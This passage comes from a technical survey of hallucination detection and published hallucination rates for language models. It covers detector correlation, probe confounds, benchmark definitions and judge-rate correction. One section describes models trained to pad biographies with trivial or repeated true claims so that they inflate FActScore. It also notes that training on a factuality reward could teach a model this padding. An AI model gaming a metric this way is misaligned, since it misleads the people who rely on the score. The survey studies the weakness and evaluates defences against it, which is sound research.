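The 9.6% overlap may also be low because it is measured over all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Ding looked only at GPQA questions that two models both got wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 such questions, about twice as many as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which could be chance.

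Adding more models reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't eliminate it. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were all wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper counts four of the six as genuine shared errors. In one of these, every model gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. A second model therefore helps catch mistakes specific to the first, but is less useful when both have learned the same convention or misconception.

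### Padding a text with easy truths

Reference checkers can catch an error no matter how often the model repeats it, but a writer can make the error count for less by adding trivial true claims. FActScore counts every claim equally. Suppose the source supports 7 of a biography's 10 claims, for a score of 70%. Adding ten trivial truths, such as "she was a person" and "she existed", raises the score to 17 of 20, or 85%. The biography still has the same three errors, and the reader learns nothing new. Restating the subject's birthplace in ten different ways would raise the score just as much.

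Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained Mistral 7B and the much older, weaker GPT-2 to exploit this weakness. They scored the resulting biographies with and without a filter, also called Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
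| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies by writing almost nothing of substance. Mistral's trivial biographies still scored 84.8% on SAFE, which checks claims against web searches.

Core selects claims after a model has split the text and before the judge checks them. It starts with a list of claims that are true of nearly anyone, which a user or a language model can write. A small model then estimates the probability of each claim in the biography given those trivial ones, and the claim's weight is

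w(c) = −log P(c | trivial claims)

Core picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another. It also requires a minimum share of the claims to follow from the sentences they came from. "She was a person" is nearly certain, so its weight is close to 0 and Core can leave it out. If a text says both that Malvoy was born in Bergen and that she was born in Bergen in 1931, Core can keep only one of these claims, and the more specific one has the greater weight. In the example above, Core would bring the score back to 7 out of 10, as long as the original ten claims did not overlap.

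Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 falsify about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies. Adding enough trivial or repetitive sentences to the falsified versions raised their FActScores above those of the originals, but this never happened when the scores were computed with Core.

These tests show that Core resists padding, but without human labels they can't show that 49.6% is a better estimate than 54.0% for Mistral's ordinary biographies. Core's effect on unpadded text varies. *DnDScore* (2024) found that Core changed FActScores by at most two points for every method of preparing the claims except one, where the score fell by almost four. But on ordinary answers to medical questions, Core lowered SAFE's score from 83.4% to 71.3%. A filter like this is most valuable when developers use a factuality score as a training reward, because training could otherwise teach the model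 to pad.

### True claims that make a false whole

A text can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else on Wikipedia. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the paragraph has a FActScore of 100%.

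D-FActScore, Chiang and Lee's alternative to FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It matches each group to one Wikipedia article and checks the claims against that article alone. Annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three now-obsolete models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
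| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The change reversed the order of Llama 2 and Tulu. Llama 2 copied more sentences from the passages in its prompt, which kept its individual claims accurate, but it mixed up different people more often. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order as the annotators but lowered Llama 2's score by only 9 points, compared with 16 in the human evaluation.

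All the names were ambiguous, and the prompts often contained passages about several namesakes, so mix-ups were far more likely than usual. Min and colleagues avoided this in their original test by choosing people with a single matching Wikipedia page. D-FActScore also can't detect a false connection between true claims. In Chiang and Lee's example, a sentence says Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

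The order of events can imply a false connection too. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) describe a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy goes out with John. If a summary mentions the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. The researchers built MontageLie, a benchmark of such cases, from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o mini wrote a new summary as if the events had happened in the shuffled order.

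FActScore's AUROC for telling the correct summaries from the shuffled ones was 0.50, no better than guessing. AlignScore, which checks whole sentences, reached 0.57. Using GPT-4o mini to compare the entire summary with its source gave the best result of the existing methods, 0.64.

Zheng and colleagues then added a check on order. Their DoveScore separates events from descriptions, checks both against the source, and compares the order of the supported events in the summary with their order in the source:

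DoveScore = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D

Here α is the share of claims that are events, S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and S_O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but 14 of the 28 event pairs are in the wrong order. Its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60, while its FActScore is 1.

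DoveScore reached an AUROC of 0.65 on MontageLie, barely above the 0.64 from having the judge read the whole summary, so the experiment is much better evidence of the weakness than of a solution. DoveScore also did worse when only a few events were out of order, scoring 0.58 on the most lightly shuffled summaries. Both results used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, as the judge, and stronger judges may do better.

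### What internal-state detectors respond to

Probes and similar detectors need neither a reference text nor extra samples, and they did comparatively well on persistent errors. It is less clear whether they respond to falsehood itself. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested three scores computed from the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden score and matrix entropy measure how spread out the hidden states are, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

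They wrote simple answers to multiplication, history and counting questions, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", then changed one property at a time. The table shows each score's AUROC for telling the changed answers from the originals, with all three subjects mixed.

| Change to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
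| Hedge, such as "probably" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repeated with contradictory numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three scores detected wrong numbers only slightly better than chance, and all responded more strongly to hedging, even though the hedged answers were correct. An AUROC of 0.03 means the contradictory answers almost always had lower hidden scores than the originals. Irrelevant answers had higher scores than the originals, so no single cut-off could catch both. Even these results are probably optimistic, because Yeats and colleagues report each figure from whichever of the model's 32 layers performed best.

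Mixing subjects caused much of the difficulty. On multiplication alone, the hidden score's AUROC for the largest errors was 0.92, but the score's typical value differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with copies in which the number was 1, 2 or 5 higher or lower. This raised the AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96. The correction is easy to apply to numerical answers but harder to apply to biographies, which have no obvious set of alternatives.

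Pooling tasks with different hallucination rates can also inflate detectors' scores, which is a risk in Cherif's comparison too. RAGTruth contains answers to questions, summaries, and texts written from structured data. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-based texts, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that flagged every data-based text and nothing else. The rule had an AUROC of 0.71, while three published detectors that use internal states scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

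One of these, ReDeEP, scored 0.73 on the whole dataset but only 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-based texts. Most of its apparent accuracy therefore came from differences between the tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues also found that a probe could identify the data-based texts perfectly from Llama's hidden states, so a detector trained on all three tasks could learn to recognise the task instead of the errors. When they moved detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, their overall AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55.

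An answer's wording can also reveal whether it is correct. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a model's internal states. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96, but its AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions.

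DRIFT and an older probe, SAPLMA, did better on HaluBench, where both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B. But the wording comparison scored 0.77 there, so wording may explain part of this result too. On RAGTruth, the two probes scored 0.47 and 0.46. *PARALLAX* concludes that all 22 methods were close to guessing on that dataset, but its results table gives one of them an AUROC of 0.78.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) found a much stronger signal in RAGTruth by using an observer, a model that reads the text but did not write it. A probe on the observer's hidden states scored 0.894 with the tasks pooled and 0.859 when the score was computed for each task and averaged, so differences between tasks explain only a little of its accuracy. Training data may help explain the contrast with *PARALLAX*, which trained probes with up to 49,164 inputs on only 400 RAGTruth examples. But the observer's probe was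 trained on RAGTruth's own labels, so its result does not show that it would work on a new dataset, where the detectors in the other two studies usually failed.

### Typical errors of each method

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections.

| Method | Typical misses | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reference checking | True claims in a misleading combination or order; false claims worded like the source | True claims that the source does not mention; paraphrases; claims whose evidence is scattered through a long document |
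| Sampling consistency | Errors that the model repeats in every sample | True details that most samples leave out; correct answers that vary in how specific they are |
| Internal-state detectors | Errors in subjects or datasets unlike the training data | Hedged but correct answers; correct answers on tasks where errors are common |
| Human labels | Errors that only a less obvious source reveals | True claims that the annotators' source does not mention |

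## Hallucination rates published for current models

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from under 1% to over 80%. In February 2026, Fan, Delsad and colleagues reported a rate of 53.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking in *HalluHard*. OpenAI's own tests had found errors in only 0.8% of the same model's claims, according to the news site aigazine. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that rate for a model Google had not yet released.

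The rates differ mainly because the tests count different things. The 4.2% figure comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The table compares it with HalluHard and a test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | HalluHard | OpenAI's flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Short answer | Claim with a citation; whole response for code | Whole response |
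| Verifier | Language model with an answer key | Language model that searches the web and reads sources | Not stated |
| Refusals | Count in the denominator, which lowers the rate | Contain no claims, so mostly drop out | Not stated |
| Questions | Expert-level facts | Three-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and code | Conversations in which users reported factual errors |
| Search allowed | No | Some models tested both ways | Not stated |

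### What the 4.2% is a share of

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used leading models' results to keep the set difficult. The prompt tells the model under test that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model marks each answer correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, on a question about the heating value of coal coke, 24.8 is correct and 25 is partly correct.

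The published hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

so correct answers don't enter into it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 4 wrong, and declines the other 36. It is wrong on 4% of all questions, 6.25% of those it attempted (4/64) and 10% of those it didn't answer correctly (4/40). Artificial Analysis would report 10%.

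The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it answers about 12% of questions incorrectly. Voss's article implies that Gemini 4 Carbon has an accuracy of at least 45%. That model's net score can't exceed 64, the third-highest on the leaderboard, so its accuracy is at most about 66%.

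| Per 100 questions | Example | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 79 | 45 to 66 |
| Wrong | 4 | 12 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Declined or partly right | 36 | 9 | 33 to 53 |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 6.25% | 13% | 2% to 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 10% | 57% | 4.2% |

The model with the most correct answers therefore has a hallucination rate of about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). It rarely declines to answer, so most of its responses that aren't correct are errors. The 4.2% that Voss describes as a rate "on factual questions" corresponds to about two wrong answers or fewer per hundred questions, rather than four.

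Carbon gives fewer correct answers than Fable, but it is the better choice for users who are harmed by a wrong answer more than about four times as much as they benefit from a correct one. This holds even at the low end of Carbon's possible accuracy.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. On the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Among the models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, and Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of about 49%, calculated from its published accuracy and net score. But Haiku got only 16% of questions right, and about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 46% for Opus, leaving aside partly correct answers.

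Hallucination rates are easier to compare between models with similar accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, so GPT-5 more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

Low rates are also based on few errors. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and tests each model once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Carbon's 4.2% therefore represents between 43 and 69 wrong answers, and chance could change that rate by about a percentage point. The rate is too imprecise to distinguish Carbon from Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 4%.

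### Claims with citations in HalluHard

HalluHard has 950 opening questions. After the model answers one, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each prompt tells the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims. In law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues checked up to five claims from each response, or at most 1,500 per model and subject. The judge looks for the cited source and reads it in full where possible. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the content.

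Code rarely comes with citations, so for code the judge reads the whole response and flags it if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The overall average therefore combines three rates measured per claim with one measured per response.

| Hallucination rate (%) | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
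| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Code | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Newer models have replaced both of these. Their averages are above 50% only without search, when a model has to recall both a fact and a source that states it. The rates also count true claims that the cited source doesn't support, so they aren't shares of false statements. On research questions without search, 28.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims had a faulty reference, and 73.8% had content that the source didn't support. With search, faulty references fell to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to PDF papers, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

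The multi-turn format also adds errors in the subjects with citations, where hallucination rates rose in later turns and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again. In code, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

The form of the question also affects how often a model declines. Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions on obscure or invented subjects, and the models refused far more often than in the long conversations. They were better at declining questions about invented artworks and papers than questions about real but little-known ones. AA-Omniscience asks short questions and invites refusals, so a cautious model can do much better there than on HalluHard.

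Errors by the judge can't explain much of the gap between HalluHard's rates and the 0.8% that OpenAI reported. In a check of just over 120 claims from the research questions, the judge agreed with the consensus of two annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content. Even if every disagreement had been a false alarm, HalluHard's rates would still be far higher than OpenAI's.

### Developers' own figures

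OpenAI's 0.8% comes from prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access judged the responses. Most claims in such conversations are probably much easier to get right than the details of a little-cited paper. The figure for the same tests is higher when counted by response, with aigazine reporting that 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses had at least one major error. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a response with ten claims has nearly a 10% chance of containing an error.

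OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measured how often responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use.

Testing on conversations that users flagged can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of prompts, and their errors are independent. If both are tested on conversations where users flagged the older model's errors, the older model may repeat most of its mistakes, while the newer one will be wrong on about 5%. The newer model will look far better, although the two are equally accurate overall. How much this affects Astra's result depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

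Developers sometimes publish only the relative change in hallucination rate. Claimer's *Public evidence library* lists OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, including 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on user-flagged conversations. The first figure could mean a drop from 40% to 19% or from 2% to 0.95%.

### One model on several tests

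GPT-5 is no longer current, but it has results from enough tests to show how much a hallucination rate can vary with the choice of test. LongFact, in the table below, tests long answers on well-documented subjects. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on the author's own biography.

| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Monperrus's biography | Hallucinations found | None |
| LongFact, without search | Unsupported claims | About 1% |
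| OpenAI's ChatGPT-style prompts | Incorrect claims | 1.1% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT-style prompts | Responses with a major error | 7.3% |
| AA-Omniscience, 2025 version | Wrong answers, out of all questions | About 49% |
| HalluHard, without search | Average of claim and response rates | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience, 2025 version | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 81% |

The AA-Omniscience figures are for high reasoning effort, while the HalluHard figure is for the default. Even within HalluHard, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions varied with reasoning effort, from 46.4% with reasoning off to 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

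Each test can show whether a later model improved on GPT-5, although none of these figures is GPT-5's general hallucination rate. Between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share of incorrect claims in OpenAI's test fell from 1.1% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 27%. HalluHard's average rate fell from 64.8% to 53.8%, a relative drop of 17%, though its rates were about sixty times higher than OpenAI's. The size of the improvement depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the model between these two, had a rate of 1.5% in OpenAI's test, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 47% lower than that.

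Scores from different dates are comparable only if the test stays the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades AA-Omniscience and updated the published scores. In October, it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores although the models hadn't changed. Comparing a 2025 score for one model with a November 2026 score for another therefore can't show how much the newer model improved.

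Comparisons across tasks are even riskier, because a model can follow a document closely but guess when it has none. The company Vectara ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents, originally using its own trained detector, HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that Vectara later added a language-model judge guided by human-labelled examples because of the limits of existing detectors. Voss quotes Vectara's rates of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alongside Carbon's 4.2%. These rates do not establish that Gemini 2.5 Flash is more reliable than Carbon, and Jackson and colleagues single out its September 2025 version for a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

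### Answers that change from day to day

A published rate usually describes a model's answers on one occasion. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks for its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, using benchmark answers they had prepared. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

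Full Fact judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and when the wording of the question changed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, but Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. Some chatbots also presented outdated information as current, or rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

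A policy or a statistic may change overnight, so a changed answer can be correct and an unchanged one can be wrong. Full Fact's annotators could tell these cases apart because they had answers to check against, which a test based only on consistency would lack.

When a test has few questions, its results can vary greatly from day to day. Suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance each day of getting each of 22 questions wrong, independently of the others. On about 97% of days, it would make between one and eight errors, for an error rate of 5% to 36%.

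Large benchmarks average out most of this variation. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times on AA-Omniscience, and the standard deviation of each model's net score was below 0.005, presumably before they multiplied the score by 100, which would make it less than half a point on the published scale. But individual answers can change from run to run even when the total is stable, and someone who asks a chatbot one question sees only one answer. Adding questions also doesn't average out the effect of a developer's update or a change in search results, because many answers can shift together. Detecting such shifts requires repeating the test on different days, as Full Fact did.

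## Using several detectors and a small labelled sample together

A second detector is useful if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of hallucinated claims. If their misses are independent, only 4% of the errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12%. In general,

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

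where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses.

Detectors that share a component tend to miss the same errors. In tests by Min and colleagues, judging without evidence, self-checking and checking against Wikipedia passages all missed the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Inst-LLaMA made the final decision in all three methods, apparently based on his name each time. Only the nonparametric check, which doesn't use Inst-LLaMA, rejected the claim.

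The benefit of adding the nonparametric check depended on the judge it was paired with. On biographies written by ChatGPT, Min and colleagues found that it raised the F1 score for unsupported claims from 42.1 to 67.1 with LLaMA 65B as the judge, and from 61.9 to 70.5 with Inst-LLaMA. With ChatGPT as the judge, F1 fell from 80.2 to 77.8. The combination flagged a claim if either method did, so it caught at least as many errors as ChatGPT alone, and the drop must have come from extra false alarms. Min and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was less easily misled by names and irrelevant passages, which left less for the nonparametric check to correct.

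Two detectors may agree often because they make the same mistakes, so frequent agreement doesn't show that they make a good pair. Suppose 20% of claims are hallucinated, and each detector catches 80% of those and flags 10% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 79% of claims, and 1.2% of the claims they both accept are hallucinated. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 90% of claims, but 3.4% of the claims they both accept are hallucinated. Two very accurate detectors would also agree often, so you can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether a pair is accurate or shares mistakes.

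### Rules for combining verdicts

The simplest rules are to flag a claim if either detector flags it, or only if both do. The table shows the results of each rule for the two detectors from the last example.

| Rule | Catch rate, independent mistakes | False-alarm rate, independent mistakes | Catch rate, correlation 0.5 | False-alarm rate, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
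| Flag if either flags | 96% | 19% | 88% | 14.5% |
| Flag if both flag | 64% | 1% | 72% | 5.5% |

When the detectors' mistakes are correlated, the "either" and "both" rules each perform more like a single detector. Which rule is better depends on how the flags are used. Among 1,000 claims of which 100 are hallucinated, and with independent mistakes, the "either" rule produces 267 flags, of which 96 are correct, and the "both" rule produces 73, of which 64 are correct. The "either" rule is probably better for someone who will check every flag before publishing a medical leaflet, but a program that deletes flagged sentences without review needs the "both" rule.

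A weighted score uses more of the information:

combined score = w × first score + (1 − w) × second score

Suppose w is 0.5, every cut-off is 0.5, and one detector gives a claim 0.3. If the other gives it 0.9, the combined score is 0.6 and the claim is flagged. If the other gives it 0.55, the combined score is 0.425 and the claim passes. The "either" rule would flag the claim in each case, and the "both" rule would flag it in neither. But choosing the weight and the cut-off requires labelled claims, and the choice may not suit other texts.

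### Tests of combined detectors

Different detectors seem to have different strengths. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared a program that checks claims against reference values, an LLM judge without tools, a consistency test based on eight samples, and semantic entropy. For claims about formation energy (the energy a compound gains or loses when it forms from its elements), the consistency test caught 67% of the errors and the reference checker only 31%. The judge was precise on claims that were hard for a program to parse, but only the reference checker could supply the correct value.

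These catch rates don't show how many errors the consistency test and the reference checker would catch together. If a claim counts as caught when either one flags it, they would catch 77% of the errors if their misses were independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 67% to 98%. The researchers had also expected the consistency test to fail on rare molecular formulas because the model would repeat the same wrong answer in all eight samples, but that didn't happen. Self-consistent errors are evidently more of a problem in some subjects than in others, so it is worth measuring how much the two detectors' misses overlap on the texts in question.

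*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) combined a model's self-consistency, or how well its sampled answers agree with each other, with its agreement with a second model. On question answering, a weighted sum of the two scores performed very close to the estimated limit for any combination of them. The second model helped even when it was weaker than the first. To save computation, the method uses the second model only when the self-consistency score falls in a middle range, where it is least informative. As a result, the second model never checks errors that the first model repeats in every sample, because those errors get extreme scores.

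Pooling samples from several models can avoid this problem. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) chooses the answer by a vote across the models and calculates semantic entropy over all their samples together. Suppose Berit Malvoy studied in Copenhagen, but one model answers Oslo in all ten of its samples, while two others always answer Copenhagen. The first model's own entropy is 0, but the pooled entropy is 0.64 and Copenhagen wins the vote. If two of the three models answer Oslo, the pooled entropy is still 0.64, but the wrong answer wins. If all three answer Oslo, the pooled entropy is 0 and doesn't reveal the error.

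Other tests found no gain. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) built three ensembles of LLM detectors from mixed model families. Their F1 scores were steadier than those of single models, all above or close to 60%, but none beat the best single model on any measure. The researchers suspect that the models made the same mistakes. The steadier scores still have some value for someone starting a new project, who would not know in advance which single model will be best.

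Cherif tried choosing one detector for each answer instead of combining their scores. A small classifier predicted how risky an answer was from features such as its length and the complexity of the question. High-risk answers went to a detector that asks the model to rate its own claims, moderate-risk answers to a self-consistency test, and the rest to a cheap NLI model. This cut the cost by a factor of about 1.7 but lowered the AUROC from 0.688, for self-rating alone, to 0.634. Using self-consistency for every answer would have scored 0.638. Cherif trained the classifier on the full benchmark results, so 0.634 may be too high.

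Earlier results are just as mixed. Tan and colleagues' second-model probe helped, but Kulkarni and colleagues' ensemble did well only on some datasets. A combination of detectors therefore needs testing on labelled examples, like any other detector.

### Correcting a biased rate

Labels can also correct the overall rate that a detector reports, even if its individual verdicts stay as they are. Solving the earlier formula for the reported rate gives

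true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 epidemiology paper on screening tests, corrects the share of claims a detector flags for the detector's error rates. Detector A from the section on agreement between metrics flags 90% of hallucinated claims and 40% of correct ones. If it flags 45% of a model's claims, the estimated hallucination rate is (45 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 10%.

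The answer is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. Estimating the false-alarm rate at 35% instead of 40% would have given (45 − 35) / (90 − 35) = 18%. An error of that size is easy to make, because a false-alarm rate of 40% estimated from 180 correct claims has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

Mistakes in the measured catch rate or false-alarm rate distort the estimate more when the detector is worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) identifies the key quantity as the denominator, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, known as Youden's J. A mistake in either rate shifts the estimate roughly in proportion to 1/J. If detector A caught only 50% of hallucinated claims, J would be 0.1, and a one-point error in the false-alarm rate could move the estimate from 10% to 18%.

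### When the correction made things worse

Godbole and Jia tested the formula on RAGTruth, which contains human-labelled text from six systems. They used one system's labels to measure the catch and false-alarm rates of MiniCheck-7B, applied the correction to the other five systems, and repeated this with each system in turn. They also used the labels to choose a new cut-off in two ways, either by matching the reported rate to the labelled rate as closely as possible or by maximising balanced accuracy. The table shows the average distance from the true rate, in percentage points.

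| Texts | Uncorrected | Formula | Cut-off matched to the rate | Cut-off for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts from business data (Yelp) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction formula made the estimates worse on three of the four sets. On the CNN/DM summaries, nearly all of the added error came from calibrating on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, two of the six systems. Calibrating on GPT-4 left an average error of 18.2 points, and calibrating on GPT-3.5, the most accurate system, left 65.6. Calibrating on any of the other four systems, three Llama models and Mistral, left an average error of 1.8 to 2.4 points, which was lower than with no correction.

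GPT-3.5 was a poor choice for calibration because only 0.8% of its claims were hallucinated, leaving very few from which to estimate the catch rate. The published figures are consistent with MiniCheck-7B catching one of six hallucinated claims, or 17%, compared with 63% across all six systems. MiniCheck-7B flagged about 2% of GPT-3.5's correct claims and 17.9% of all Llama 2 7B's claims. The corrected rate for Llama is therefore (17.9 − 2) / (17 − 2), which is more than 100%, so Godbole and Jia's procedure cuts it back to 100%. The true rate was 13.5%. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the lowest error rate.

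Matching the cut-off to the labelled rate worked on all four sets and needs no estimate of the catch rate. It makes misses and false alarms cancel out on the labelled system, but they must also roughly cancel out on the others. They don't always, and on the Yelp texts the worst error for a single system still averaged 13.1 points. The method also needs a detector that gives a score, since a "yes" or "no" has no cut-off to move. Maximising balanced accuracy backfired because it gives the two classes equal weight. When few claims are hallucinated, even a modest rise in the false-alarm rate produces many extra flags.

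### When labels alone are better

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how uncertain the corrected rate is. In terms of hallucinated claims, its variance is approximately

[r(1 − r)/N + t² × c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/n₀] / (c − f)²

where r is the reported rate over N claims, t the corrected rate, c the catch rate, f the false-alarm rate, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of labelled claims that are hallucinated and correct. Scoring more claims with the detector shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only with more labels.

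Anyone with labels could also estimate the hallucination rate from those alone, without the detector. Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction is more precise than this, given the same number of labels and unlimited detector verdicts. A detector that is equally accurate on hallucinated and correct claims must be at least 85% accurate, and at 85% the correction is more precise only if about half the claims are hallucinated. At 90% accuracy, it is more precise when the true hallucination rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, when the rate is between about 6% and 94%.

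Many judges don't meet this standard. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Counting the human votes alone would have been more precise than correcting the scores of any of the seven judges. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the standard on an easier benchmark.

In one of their examples, only about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but this case is unusually easy. The judge passes 30% of the answers, the same share it would pass if all of them were wrong. The estimated accuracy is therefore zero, and the part of the interval below zero is discarded. If the same judge passed 50% of the answers, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

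### Prediction-powered inference

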